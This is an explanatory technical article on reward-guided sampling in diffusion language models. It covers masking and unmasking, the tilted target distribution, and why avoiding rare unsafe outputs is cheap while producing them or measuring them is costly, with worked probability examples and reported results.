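# Reward-guided sampling against rare unsafe outputs in diffusion language models

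## How masked diffusion models write text and what reward steering asks of them

A diffusion language model writes by refining a whole passage over many steps. Most large language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they add one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with every position blank, or masked, and fills the positions in any order until no blanks remain. Reward-guided sampling alters these steps so that a score on the result, such as a safety classifier's, shapes the text without changing the model's weights. This is appealing for safety because a developer could lower the share of harmful outputs, or change what counts as harmful, without retraining the model.

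### Masking and unmasking a sentence

Take the sentence "They sell fresh bread at the corner shop" and count each word as one token, which makes eight. Training needs damaged copies of it, and a fixed forward process makes them. Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, define it by a noise level t that runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (all blank). At level t the process keeps each token with probability α_t and otherwise puts a mask in its place, independently at every position; α_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as t rises. With the simplest schedule, α_t = 1 − t, a draw at t = 0.5 might look like this:

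```
They  □  fresh  □  at  the  □  □
```

Four masks is the average here. Another draw could have three, or six.

The denoiser is a network that takes a partly masked text and predicts, for each position, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training raises the probability of the masked tokens. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) weights the training loss by 1/t, where t is the masking probability, and the weighted loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text. This bound distinguishes these models from older fill-in-the-blank networks with a fixed masking rate, because it means that the denoiser, run repeatedly, defines a probability distribution over whole texts.

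Writing runs the process backwards. Going from noise level t to a lower level s, the sampler copies every token that is already visible, and it reveals each masked position with probability

(α_s − α_t) / (1 − α_t),

drawing the token there from the denoiser's probabilities. Four equal steps under the simple schedule give reveal probabilities of 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which comes to two new tokens per step on average. One run might go:

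```
t = 1      □     □     □      □      □   □    □       □
t = 0.75   □     □     □      bread  □   the  □       □
t = 0.5    □     □     fresh  bread  □   the  □       shop
t = 0.25   □     □     fresh  bread  at  the  corner  shop
t = 0      They  sell  fresh  bread  at  the  corner  shop
```

The denoiser runs once per step, each time with more of the text filled in. Each forward pass is called a generator evaluation, the usual unit for measuring sampling compute. This run uses four, so twenty drafts of the same sentence would use eighty. Sahoo and colleagues point out that if a step reveals nothing and the denoiser does not depend on t, the sampler can reuse the previous output and skip a pass.

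The last step of the run can produce an ungrammatical sentence. Both "They sell" and "She sells" fit the two open positions, so a good denoiser splits its probability between "They" and "She" at the first and between "sell" and "sells" at the second. The sampler then draws the two words separately and can end up with "She sell", an example from Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*. This happens because the denoiser gives a separate list of probabilities for each position, not a probability for each combination of words. Listing every combination would be impractical: LLaDA, the model of Nie and colleagues, has a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens, so two positions alone have about 16 billion possible fillings. Revealing one position per step removes the error, since each word then depends on the words already revealed, but it takes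 as many evaluations as there are tokens. On maths and coding tests, Nie and colleagues found that LLaDA's accuracy rose as the number of steps approached the length of the answer.

Sahoo and colleagues' reverse step picks the positions to reveal at random. LLaDA usually picks them by confidence instead. Its sampler takes the most probable token at each masked position, keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities and masks the rest again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the base model's score from 52.3 to 64.7 per cent. The instruction-tuned model scored only 12.9 per cent with the same rule, against 72.0 for random choice, because training had padded short answers with end-of-text tokens and the sampler picked those first. Filling the answer in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, with the confidence rule inside each block, raised the score to 73.8 per cent.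 As Nie and colleagues write it, the confidence rule contains no randomness, so ten drafts from one prompt would be identical. Any steering method that compares drafts, or uses the probability of an unsafe one, needs a sampler that draws tokens at random.

Nie and colleagues call their rule "low-confidence remasking", but the name is misleading. *MDPO* (2025) observes that the rule scores only positions that were masked when the step began, so tokens revealed in earlier steps stay fixed. Ordinary masked diffusion has this restriction in general because the forward process leaves each position with either its original token or a mask, so the reverse process has to treat any visible token as the original. Wang and colleagues built a sampler that removes the restriction by returning visible tokens to the mask with a probability σ_t that the user sets. The sampler also raises the probability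 of revealing masked positions, which keeps the expected share of masks at each noise level unchanged and lets it work with an existing denoiser without retraining.

Uniform-state diffusion models do not use a mask. Their forward process replaces a token with a random one from the vocabulary. Because no position is ever marked as settled, any token can change at any step. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of model in one notation. The difference matters a good deal for safety. If a masked model reveals an abusive word at step 5, guidance at step 40 can change the words around it but cannot remove it, so the only remedy is to abandon the draft. Remasking samplers and uniform-state models can still replace the word at a late step.

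### The models in the experiments and in use

Most experiments on steering use one of three masked models. The smallest is MDLM, from Sahoo and colleagues. Its public checkpoint has 12 transformer layers and was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. It was not trained to follow instructions, so researchers give it an opening and score the continuation. For example, *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) uses prompts like "Once upon a time" and 50 denoising steps for 100 tokens.

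Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and then on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. They did no reinforcement learning, a stage at which developers commonly train a model to refuse harmful requests, so any refusals from the original release come from the earlier stages. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) built Dream, described in *Dream 7B*, from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model. They converted it with 580 billion tokens of diffusion training, followed by 1.8 million instruction pairs. The three models are therefore rather different. One only continues text, and the other two are assistants, one of which inherits its weights from a conventional model.

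The field has moved past all three. In June 2026, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced a Google text diffusion model with up to four times faster generation. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes an open-weight model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time. It starts from the autoregressive Gemma 4 and refines text in blocks of 256 tokens. Yusuf and colleagues class it as a uniform-state model. It produces about 20 tokens per forward pass, so a block takes about thirteen passes. This makes generation fast but steering harder, because there are only about thirteen steps at which to steer each block.

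The company Inception sells access to its Mercury models. Mercury 3 is available through Inception's own interface and through hosts such as OpenRouter and Vercel, at a claimed 1,068 tokens per second, according to iXBT Live's *Inception представила Mercury 3*. TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* cautions that the performance figures are the company's own. IlSoftware.it's *Il modello AI Mercury 2.5 oltre ogni limite* reports one example from Inception, in which Augment Code runs Mercury to compress context and select tools for software agents. Much of that text goes to other programs, which may act on it before anyone reads it.

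### The distribution that steering aims at

Steering needs a target, and "safer text" is too vague to be one. The standard choice starts from a reward r(x), a number for each finished text x, in this setting mostly a classifier's score for safety or toxicity. Write p(x) for the probability that the base model, with its sampler, produces x. The tilted distribution is

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z,

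where Z is the average of exp(λ r(x)) over the base model's outputs and makes the probabilities sum to one. The number λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 nothing changes. At λ = 10, which Yadala Chanchu and colleagues use, a text that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of about 22,000 in relative odds. Two texts with equal rewards keep the odds they had, and this is the attraction of the definition: it shifts the model towards the reward and otherwise leaves its habits alone. It also inherits every mistake in the reward. A harmful text that the classifier scores as harmless gains as much as a truly harmless one.

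The sign of r determines whether the sampler favours or avoids toxic text. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues reward toxicity to test whether a sampler can find text that MDLM seldom generates. A safety application uses the same formula to penalise toxicity, but success at finding toxic text does not establish that a sampler can avoid it.

The reward applies to finished texts, whereas the sampler has to act on unfinished ones. What connects them is the value of a partial text,

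V(x_t) = the expected value of exp(λ r(x)) over the ways the base model could finish x_t.

For a finished text this is just exp(λ r(x)); for the fully masked start it is Z. The ideal step from x_t to the next state x_s is then the base model's step, reweighted by the ratio of the two values:

q(x_s | x_t) = p(x_s | x_t) × V(x_s) / V(x_t).

These probabilities sum to one without further adjustment, because V(x_t) is by definition the average of V(x_s) over the base model's next steps.

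A toy case with two masked positions, "They sell □ □ at the corner shop", shows that the steps together produce the right target distribution. For the first position, the denoiser gives "fresh" probability 0.8 and "stale" 0.2. For the second, it gives "bread" and "fish" 0.5 each, regardless of the first word. A classifier flags only "stale fish", which stands in for an unsafe phrase. The reward is −1 for flagged text and 0 for any other, and λ is ln 10 (about 2.3), so flagged text has weight 0.1 and all other text has weight 1. The denoiser produces "stale fish" with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so Z = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.

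| Phrase | Base probability | exp(λr) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fresh bread | 0.40 | 1 | 0.440 |
| fresh fish | 0.40 | 1 | 0.440 |
| stale bread | 0.10 | 1 | 0.110 |
| stale fish | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.011 |

If the sampler fills the first gap before the second, the value after "fresh" is 1 because every completion is safe. The value after "stale" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The ideal first step therefore picks "stale" with probability 0.2 × 0.55 / 0.91 = 0.121, down from 0.2, even though the word is harmless on its own. Given "stale", the ideal second step picks "fish" with probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.55 = 0.091. The product of these two probabilities is 0.011, which matches the table's value for "stale fish". The 0.55 cancels in this product. In a run of any length, each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel and leave the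 original probability multiplied by exp(λ r(x)) / Z.

Steering only the second word would have left the probability of "stale" at 0.2 and that of "stale fish" at 0.018, so the look-ahead in the first step helps even in this example.

Filling both gaps in a single step is worse. The ideal step then has to reweight the four word pairs jointly, which separate draws cannot do. Even if the sampler has the exact tilted probability for each position, 0.121 for "stale" and 0.451 for "fish", independent draws still produce "stale fish" with probability 0.054, five times the target. Neither word is objectionable alone; only the combination is harmful. A model that reveals twenty tokens per pass can make this error in many combinations of words.

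### Why nobody can compute the exact step

A 100-token text with LLaDA's vocabulary has about 10^510 possible endings, compared with four in the toy example. Computing the exact value requires the classifier's score and the base model's probability for each of them. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues make the same point about the ideal step, whose exact normaliser requires a sum over every possible sequence at every step.

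Estimating the value by sampling completions is possible but takes a lot of compute. In a 50-step run, completing the draft once after each step would add 49 + 48 + … + 0 = 1,225 denoiser evaluations to the original 50, and this would give only one noisy estimate per step for a single draft. Practical methods therefore replace the value with an approximation that takes less compute, commonly the classifier's score on the denoiser's immediate guess at the finished text. Much of what follows depends on how good that guess is when most of the text is still masked.

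### Where one can intervene

The sampler cannot take the ideal step, but it can approximate it or do without it at four places. The most direct is the denoiser's output. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, shift its token probabilities away from a negation set, a collection of example texts to avoid, before the sampler draws anything. Other methods follow the gradient of a reward. If the shift is easy to compute, this adds few or no generator evaluations, but the sampler still draws each position separately and so has the same weakness as in the toy example.

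Another method leaves the probabilities unchanged and denoises several drafts together, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. This selects among whole drafts, so it can take combinations of words into account, but it takes roughly one full run per draft. The last method lets the base model finish, then rejects flagged texts or keeps the best of N. The classifier then works on complete text, which it was built for. This is also the only method available to a customer who receives just the finished text through a commercial interface, whereas open weights like DiffusionGemma's permit all four.

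The last option is to change the model's weights. Fine-tuning against the reward is meant to make the model's ordinary step match the ideal one, so that generating each text afterward takes no more compute than before. The extra compute goes into training, which the developer must repeat whenever they change the reward or the steering strength.

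## What changes when unsafe outputs are rare

How hard it is to steer a model with any of these methods depends on the base rate, ε, which is the share of the unsteered model's outputs that are unsafe over a stated set of prompts. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues report a toxic share of 0.003 for MDLM continuing 15 neutral openings. At this base rate, steering away from toxic text is nearly trivial, but steering towards it is hard.

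### One filter, two directions

If a perfect reward only labels texts as allowed or forbidden, the target is the base model's distribution with the forbidden texts removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that no other distribution that obeys the constraint is closer to the base model. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(target probability / base probability) over texts drawn from the target. This divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are the same.

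Let Z be the share of the base model's outputs that pass the filter. Scaling up divides the probability of every passing text by Z, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 1/Z for every text the target can produce. The average is therefore

KL(target ‖ base) = ln(1/Z).

The simplest way to sample from the target is to draw texts from the base model until one passes. This reproduces the target exactly and takes 1/Z draws on average, where Z is 1 − ε if the aim is to avoid unsafe text and ε if the aim is to produce it.

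| With ε = 0.003 | Avoiding unsafe text | Producing unsafe text |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that pass | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Average number of draws | 1.003 | 333 |
| Divergence from the base model | 0.003 nats | 5.8 nats |

If a model produces safe text 997 times in 1,000 and uses 50 denoising steps per text, sampling until it produces a safe text takes about 50 generator evaluations on average, and sampling until it produces an unsafe one takes about 16,700. Such a model is already almost identical to its safe version, so there is very little to change.

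### Why the divergence sets the number of samples

In both columns, the number of draws equals e raised to the divergence. A result about importance sampling shows that the same relation holds approximately for graded rewards. Importance sampling means drawing samples from one distribution and weighting them to represent another. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* that generating several finished texts and resampling them in proportion to exp(λr) is importance sampling with the base model as the source.

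Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a threshold for the number of samples this takes. If L is the divergence of the target from the source, exp(L + t) samples are enough for an accurate estimate and exp(L − t) are too few, once t is larger than the typical fluctuation of the log weight among the target's texts. With a yes/no reward, every passing text has the same weight, 1/Z, so the log weight does not fluctuate. L is then ln(1/Z), and the threshold is exp(L) = 1/Z, which gives the 1.003 and the 333 in the table. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives the same exponential requirement using information theory.

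The threshold of 333 draws is a rough guide, and a careful user would want more. With exactly 333, the sampler still finds no toxic text 37 per cent of the time, and reducing this to 5 per cent takes about 1,000 draws. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that as an event becomes ever rarer, the plain estimate of its probability converges only if the sample size grows faster than 1/ε, so no fixed multiple of 1/ε is enough.

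This assumes that the drafts come from the unmodified base model. A sampler that shifts its draws towards the target distribution starts with a smaller divergence and needs fewer draws. Beh and colleagues show this in a standard test case, where a Gaussian variable must land beyond a distant plane. The best-fitting Gaussian source reduces the divergence to about 0.42 nats, however far away the plane is. For text, the ideal step would do better still, because every run would end in the target distribution.

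Reward-guided samplers can partly overcome this rarity. Singhal and colleagues raised the share of toxic outputs from a text diffusion model from 0.3 to 69.7 per cent with eight particles, far fewer than the 333 plain samples needed on average to get one toxic output. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of 9 to 1,413 times over plain sampling for weather extremes with probabilities from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ in a climate model.

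These gains come from steering toward rare outputs, where rejection sampling needs many draws. When the goal is to avoid outputs that occur three times in a thousand, rejection sampling needs only 1.003 draws on average, so a better sampler could save at most 0.003 draws per output.

### How far a finite tilt lowers the rate

The yes/no filter is the limit of an infinitely strong tilt. For a finite one, take the reward of the "stale fish" example again, −1 for unsafe text and 0 for the rest. The unsafe rate under the tilted distribution is then

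εe^(−λ) / (1 − ε + εe^(−λ)).

The tilt multiplies the odds of unsafe text by e^(−λ). At λ = 3 the factor is about 1/20, so the rate falls from 0.3 per cent to about 0.015 per cent. Reducing it to one in a million takes λ = 8. At every λ, the divergence stays below the complete filter's 0.003 nats, so with a perfect reward a developer would have no reason to keep λ small.

Rewarding toxic text at the same strength, λ = 3, also multiplies its odds by 20, but toxic text is so rare to begin with that it still makes up only 5.7 per cent of outputs. Making half of the outputs toxic takes λ = 5.8.

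### Differences between prompts

The ε used so far is an average over prompts, but risk varies between prompts, and the sampler has to answer the one it receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines an elicitation probability for each query, which is the chance that one sampled output shows a given behaviour. Here ε(c) denotes this probability for prompt c.

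Suppose that 0.5 per cent of prompts lead to unsafe text 60 per cent of the time and the rest never do. The average risk is still 0.3 per cent. Now suppose the system generates eight drafts per request and returns a safe one if there is one. If every prompt carried the same 0.3 per cent risk, all eight drafts would be unsafe with probability 0.003⁸, or about 7 × 10⁻²¹. When the risk is concentrated in a few prompts, all eight drafts are unsafe in 0.6⁸, or 1.7 per cent, of requests that use those prompts. In a million requests, 5,000 would use the risky prompts, and about 84 of those would produce no safe draft.

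The discrepancy arises because the failure rate of N drafts is the average of ε(c)^N over prompts, and raising ε(c) to a power before averaging makes the worst prompts account for nearly all of the result. The same effect occurs with a finite tilt, but it is smaller. At λ = 3, the rate on the bad prompts falls from 60 to 6.9 per cent, so the overall rate falls to 0.035 per cent, more than twice what the formula would give if every prompt had a 0.3 per cent risk.

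Real failures also cluster, though less neatly. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 6,000 prompts and seven models, with roughly one response for each combination. Of 41,944 responses, 1,535 were harmful, and all of them came from 509 prompts. Which prompts led to harmful responses varied by model. Of the 509, 159 did so on exactly one model and only 18 on all seven. A list of dangerous prompts compiled on one model would therefore be unreliable for another.

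A single response per prompt can't distinguish a prompt that always fails from one that fails one time in ten. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 per cent of them over 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent. So a few prompts have a high ε(c), many have a small but positive one, and others produced no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. They also found that ordinary rewording, with no adversarial intent, can change the probability that a request gets a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

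Extra drafts help most on prompts in the middle of the range. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes borderline prompts on which a model refuses or complies depending on the random seed, and estimates that testing each prompt once misclassifies 7.6 per cent of them. A second draft for such a prompt has a real chance of differing from the first. None of these measurements come from masked diffusion models, but masked sampling would not obviously spread the risk more evenly.

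At the far end of the range, the expensive direction returns.

| Unsafe rate on the prompt | Average draws for one safe text | Divergence (nats) | All eight drafts unsafe | Unsafe rate after a tilt of λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.003 | 0.003 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0.015% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| 90% | 10 | 2.3 | 43% | 31% |
| 99.7% | 333 | 5.8 | 98% | 94% |

In the last row, safe text is the rare kind, and the amount of sampling needed depends on how rare the wanted text is for a given prompt. Steering MDLM towards toxicity is hard because toxic text is rare after "Once upon a time". A safety test built from provocative prompts can be hard because they leave the model few safe continuations. Neither kind of test is good evidence about ordinary traffic, where most prompts probably belong near the first row and a few near the last. For those few, a deployed system can return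 a fixed refusal, an option not included in the table, instead of generating hundreds of drafts to find a safe one.

### Choosing the scale of the reward

Real classifiers return a probability, and someone has to decide how to turn it into a reward. Steering toward safe outputs normally takes little compute, but a poor choice of reward can remove that advantage.

A classifier might assign two harmless texts toxic probabilities of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, a difference that wouldn't matter to a reader. With λ = 10 and the reward r = −log p(toxic), the weight exp(λr) is p(toxic)⁻¹⁰, which favours the second text by a factor of 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰. With the same λ and r = log p(safe), the weight is (1 − p(toxic))¹⁰, which favours the second text by about 1 per cent.

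| Reward | Second harmless text against the first | Text with toxic probability 0.999 against the first |
|---|---|---|
| −log p(toxic) | 10²⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| log p(safe) | 1.01 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| −p(toxic) | 1.01 | 1/22,000 |

The first two rewards penalise toxic text equally, but they treat harmless text differently, and harmless text makes up 99.7 per cent of the model's output. As p(toxic) approaches zero, log p(safe) levels off at zero, while −log p(toxic) keeps rising and so keeps rewarding further increases in the classifier's confidence. A classifier's raw logit, log(p(safe)/p(toxic)), has the same defect because it almost equals −log p(toxic) for harmless text.

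Half of a model's harmless texts might score 10⁻³ and the other half 10⁻⁵. The first reward would then suppress the higher-scoring half entirely, producing a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is 230 times the divergence needed to remove all the unsafe text. If only one text in a thousand scored 10⁻⁵, the target would consist almost wholly of those texts. The divergence would be 6.9 nats and the sample size about 1,000, so avoiding toxicity would be harder than producing it.

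The weights may not reveal that the sampler has missed the favoured texts. Eight drafts would contain none of these texts 99 per cent of the time. When that happens, all eight would have nearly the same weight, which normally indicates that a sampler is working well, even though it had missed nearly the entire target. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct such an example, with one rare point that holds half of the target's probability. Even the diagnostic they recommend, which checks whether the largest weight is a small share of the total, fails on this example.

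A developer can easily end up with the bad scale, −log p(toxic), by accident if they put a minus sign in front of a reward designed to steer towards toxicity. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues use such a reward, the logarithm of the toxic-class probability, without clipping. It is a sensible choice for steering towards toxicity because it levels off once a text is clearly toxic, and the sampler can use its slope among harmless texts to find drafts that are closer to toxic. A yes/no reward has no such slope, which is why Subedi and colleagues replace theirs with a smooth version.

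Bayes' rule also supports using log p(safe) as the reward. At λ = 1, the tilted distribution is p(x) × p(safe | x) / Z, which is the base model's distribution over text given that the classifier's label is "safe". At λ = 10, it is the distribution given ten independent "safe" labels. The third reward in the table, −p(toxic), is just as mild on harmless text but limits the penalty to a factor of about 22,000 at λ = 10. That limit could matter on a prompt where nearly every output is toxic.

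### Where rarity still costs

At a low base rate ε, safe text takes little compute to generate, but each example of *unsafe* text still takes 1/ε samples on average. This makes the steering signal hard to learn. Ten thousand unsteered texts contain about 30 unsafe ones, which is little data for teaching a network which partial texts lead to unsafe outputs, and many training batches will contain none. Estimating the value of a partial text by sampling completions has the same problem. If a draft has a 0.3 per cent chance of ending badly, four completions will all be safe 98.8 per cent of the time. Missing the risk is usually harmless, because the draft's true value is close to that of a safe text. The error becomes serious in the few drafts where the risk is climbing, and there are few of those to learn from.

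Rarity also makes detection difficult. At this base rate, 97.6 per cent of eight-draft runs contain nothing unsafe, so a working classifier and a useless one would give the same result in nearly every run a developer inspects. Even with a low false-alarm rate, a classifier can flag more harmless texts than unsafe ones.

Measuring the improvement is harder still, and the difficulty grows as steering gets better. Subedi and colleagues note that a plain estimate from N samples has a relative error of about 1/√(Nε), where ε is the rate of unsafe outputs. If steering has reduced that rate to 0.015 per cent, 10,000 steered texts should contain one or two unsafe ones, too few to distinguish the rate from one twice as high. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results, which lets them estimate probabilities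 around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Steering towards harmful text takes more compute than steering away from it, but it can help safety researchers measure how often unsafe outputs occur.

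## Scoring unfinished text and following the score's gradient

Steering during denoising depends on the value of a partial text. Since nobody can compute it exactly, samplers rely on one of three estimates.

| Estimate | What it needs | Extra cost per partial text | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score one predicted completion | A reward for finished text | One reward evaluation | The base model might never write that completion |
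| Average exp(λr) over K sampled completions | A reward for finished text | K denoising runs to the end, K reward evaluations | K samples miss rare outcomes |
| Train a network on masked text | Labelled texts and a training run | One pass of the network | The training set holds few examples of rare outcomes |

### One predicted completion

The denoiser gives probabilities for all masked positions at once, so a sampler can fill them all and score the result. *GRAS* (Kim, 2026) fills each position with its most probable token, while other samplers draw the tokens at random. Filling the positions takes almost no extra compute because the sampler already needs the same denoiser output for its next step.

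However, the tokens in such a completion may not belong together. Take "They sell □ □ at the corner shop" again, where "stale fish" is the only flagged phrase and has weight 0.1, but now let the two words depend on each other. Suppose that, filling one gap at a time, model A writes "fresh fish" half the time and "stale bread" the other half, while model B writes "fresh bread" half the time and "stale fish" the other half. Both denoisers give the same output for the masked text, with probability 0.5 each for "fresh" and "stale" in the first gap and 0.5 each for "fish" and "bread" in the second.

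| | Share of "stale fish" | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, one gap at a time | 0 | 1 |
| Model B, one gap at a time | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Either model, both gaps drawn separately | 0.25 | 0.775 |

The estimate is too low for A and too high for B. More draws do not help, because their average still converges to 0.775. The error disappears only in the last denoising step, when the sampler actually draws all remaining tokens separately.

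Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) show in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* that, for image models, the error from scoring a single predicted image grows in proportion to the tilt's strength, λ. They avoid this error by generating a few finished images from the prompt in advance and weighting each by how likely the forward process is to turn it into the current noisy image. This would fail for masked text because the forward process can turn a finished text into a given partial text only if the two agree at every visible position. After a few words are visible, probably none of the stored texts would match.

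### Scoring only finished text

Phunyaphibarn and Sung (2026), in *Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain*, argue that predicted completions are most misleading when a small change in the sequence causes a large change in the reward. They work with molecules written as strings of characters, where one wrong character can make the molecule invalid and reduce its reward to zero. A sampler that scores predictions may discard a draft that is one character away from an excellent molecule. The reward for ordinary text can also change sharply, since a single "not" can turn dangerous advice into a warning.

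Their sampler never scores an unfinished sequence. It works as follows:

1. Run the model once to get a finished sequence x.
2. Choose a random noise level and mask x to that level with the forward process.
3. Denoise the result in M steps to get another finished sequence x′.
4. Replace x with x′ with probability min(1, exp(λ(r(x′) − r(x)))), otherwise keep x, and return to step 2.

This is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which accepts or rejects proposals so that, in the long run, the chain visits each sequence in proportion to its target probability. The acceptance rule normally includes the base model's probabilities for x and x′, which a diffusion model can't supply. Here they cancel. If x_t is the masked version in between, Bayes' rule gives

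p(x) p(x_t | x) p(x′ | x_t) = p(x_t) p(x | x_t) p(x′ | x_t) = p(x′) p(x_t | x′) p(x | x_t),

so the base model is as likely to go from x to x′ through x_t as to go back, and only the rewards remain. The argument assumes that the learned reverse process matches the forward process, which a real denoiser does only approximately. Phunyaphibarn and Sung also found that denoising in a single step gave inaccurate sequences, which is why step 3 uses several.

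The comparison gave each method the same number of generator evaluations. With a masked model of drug-like molecules and a reward for the number of rings, the average was 2.0 rings without steering, 2.1 with SMC on predicted completions, 3.9 with best-of-N and 8.1 with the chain. On DNA sequences, with predicted gene-enhancer activity as the reward, the averages were 0.4, 3.1, 1.8 and 5.3, in the same order. Predicted completions were therefore nearly useless for counting rings but quite informative for DNA, and a toxicity classifier may not behave like either. The chain also needs many iterations before its samples stop depending on its starting point. The correlation between samples took up to 2,000 iterations to vanish, but one setting with a large M allowed only 88, so the evidence for the high rewards is stronger than the evidence that the chain samples the exact target.

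The method can improve safety because masking a finished text again lets the model replace an abusive word, which ordinary masked sampling cannot do. *Effective Test-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion through Iterative Refinement* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also uses reward-guided cycles of masking and denoising. If unsafe text has reward −1 and λ is 3, the chain always accepts a move from unsafe to safe text and accepts the reverse move 5 per cent of the time. Most texts are already safe, so a developer would probably run the chain only on finished texts that a classifier had flagged. On a provocative prompt, light masking could leave most of a harmful answer unmasked, and the denoiser might just restore the rest.

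### Averaging over sampled completions

In *ETS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of a partial text, which they call its energy, from completions generated over many steps, so the words in each completion fit together. At each of I guidance points, their sampler draws M candidates for the next state and has the base model finish each one K times. It averages exp(λr) over the K finished texts, with an error that shrinks as 1/√K, then picks one candidate with probability proportional to its average.

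With M = 4, K = 3 and four evenly spaced guidance points, guided sampling uses as many generator evaluations as 22 ordinary runs. The candidates account for four of these, and the completions after the first three points account for the other 12 × (3/4 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 18. To reduce this, Li and colleagues generate the completions with Fast-dLLM, which reuses stored activations and reveals several high-confidence tokens at once. This changes the distribution of the completions, so they weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the ordinary sampler to that under the fast one.

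They tested the method with LLaDA on two maths benchmarks, one science benchmark and one coding benchmark.

| Method | Average accuracy | Time relative to one run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 46.7% | 1 |
| Best-of-N | 48.9% | 17.4 |
| ETS | 51.0% | 30.6 |
| ETS with fast completions | 49.4% | 16.1 |

At about the same running time, ETS beats best-of-N by only half a percentage point. Its reward is also unlike a safety score, because it gives 1 to a completion whose answer agrees with the majority and 0 to any other. Li and colleagues recommend K = 3, based on tests on an autoregressive model. This is reasonable when right and wrong answers are both common. Three completions include both a right and a wrong answer 75 per cent of the time if half of all completions are wrong, but they include an unsafe one less than 1 per cent of the time if 0.3 per cent of all completions are unsafe.

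### What a few completions miss

If a partial text has a 5 per cent chance of ending unsafe, four sampled completions will all be safe with probability 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, and sixteen will all be safe with probability 44 per cent.

| Chance of an unsafe ending | Four completions miss it | Sixteen miss it | Completions needed to catch it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 98.8% | 95% | 998 |
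| 5% | 81% | 44% | 59 |
| 20% | 41% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 60% | 2.6% | under 0.001% | 4 |

At λ = 3 and a reward of −1 for unsafe text, the true value of the draft with 5 per cent risk is 0.95. Estimating it from four completions gives 1 if all are safe and at most 0.76 if any is unsafe. The estimate is therefore usually slightly too high, and otherwise much too low.

Missing a risk this small does little damage in itself, but the sampler also reacts late when the risk grows. With four completions, its chance of detecting the risk reaches 50 per cent only when the risk itself reaches 16 per cent. By then, a masked model may already have fixed the words that create the risk.

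Missing the rare toxic endings distorts the estimate far more when the sampler steers towards toxicity than when it steers away. With a reward of +1 for toxic text, λ = 10 and a 0.3 per cent chance of a toxic ending, the true value is about 67. Four completions give an estimate of 1 in 98.8 per cent of cases and about 5,500 or more in the rest. With a reward of −1 for toxic text, the true value is 0.997 and the usual estimate is still 1, which is almost right.

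### Training a network on masked text

Training a network moves this work to before deployment. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier on noised texts. The classifier takes the partial text x_t and outputs p(y | x_t), the probability that the finished text has label y. If y is "safe" and the classifier is perfect, this probability is the average of p(safe | x) over the completions, which is the exact value for the reward log p(safe) at λ = 1.

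Raising the classifier's output to a power γ steers harder, but the result is no longer the exact value. If half of a draft's completions are certain to be safe and the other half certain to be unsafe, the value at λ = 10 is about 0.5, because the safe half keeps its full weight. The classifier's output is also 0.5, but raising it to γ = 10 gives about 0.001. The sampler would give this draft about 500 times too little weight relative to one that is certain to end safely.

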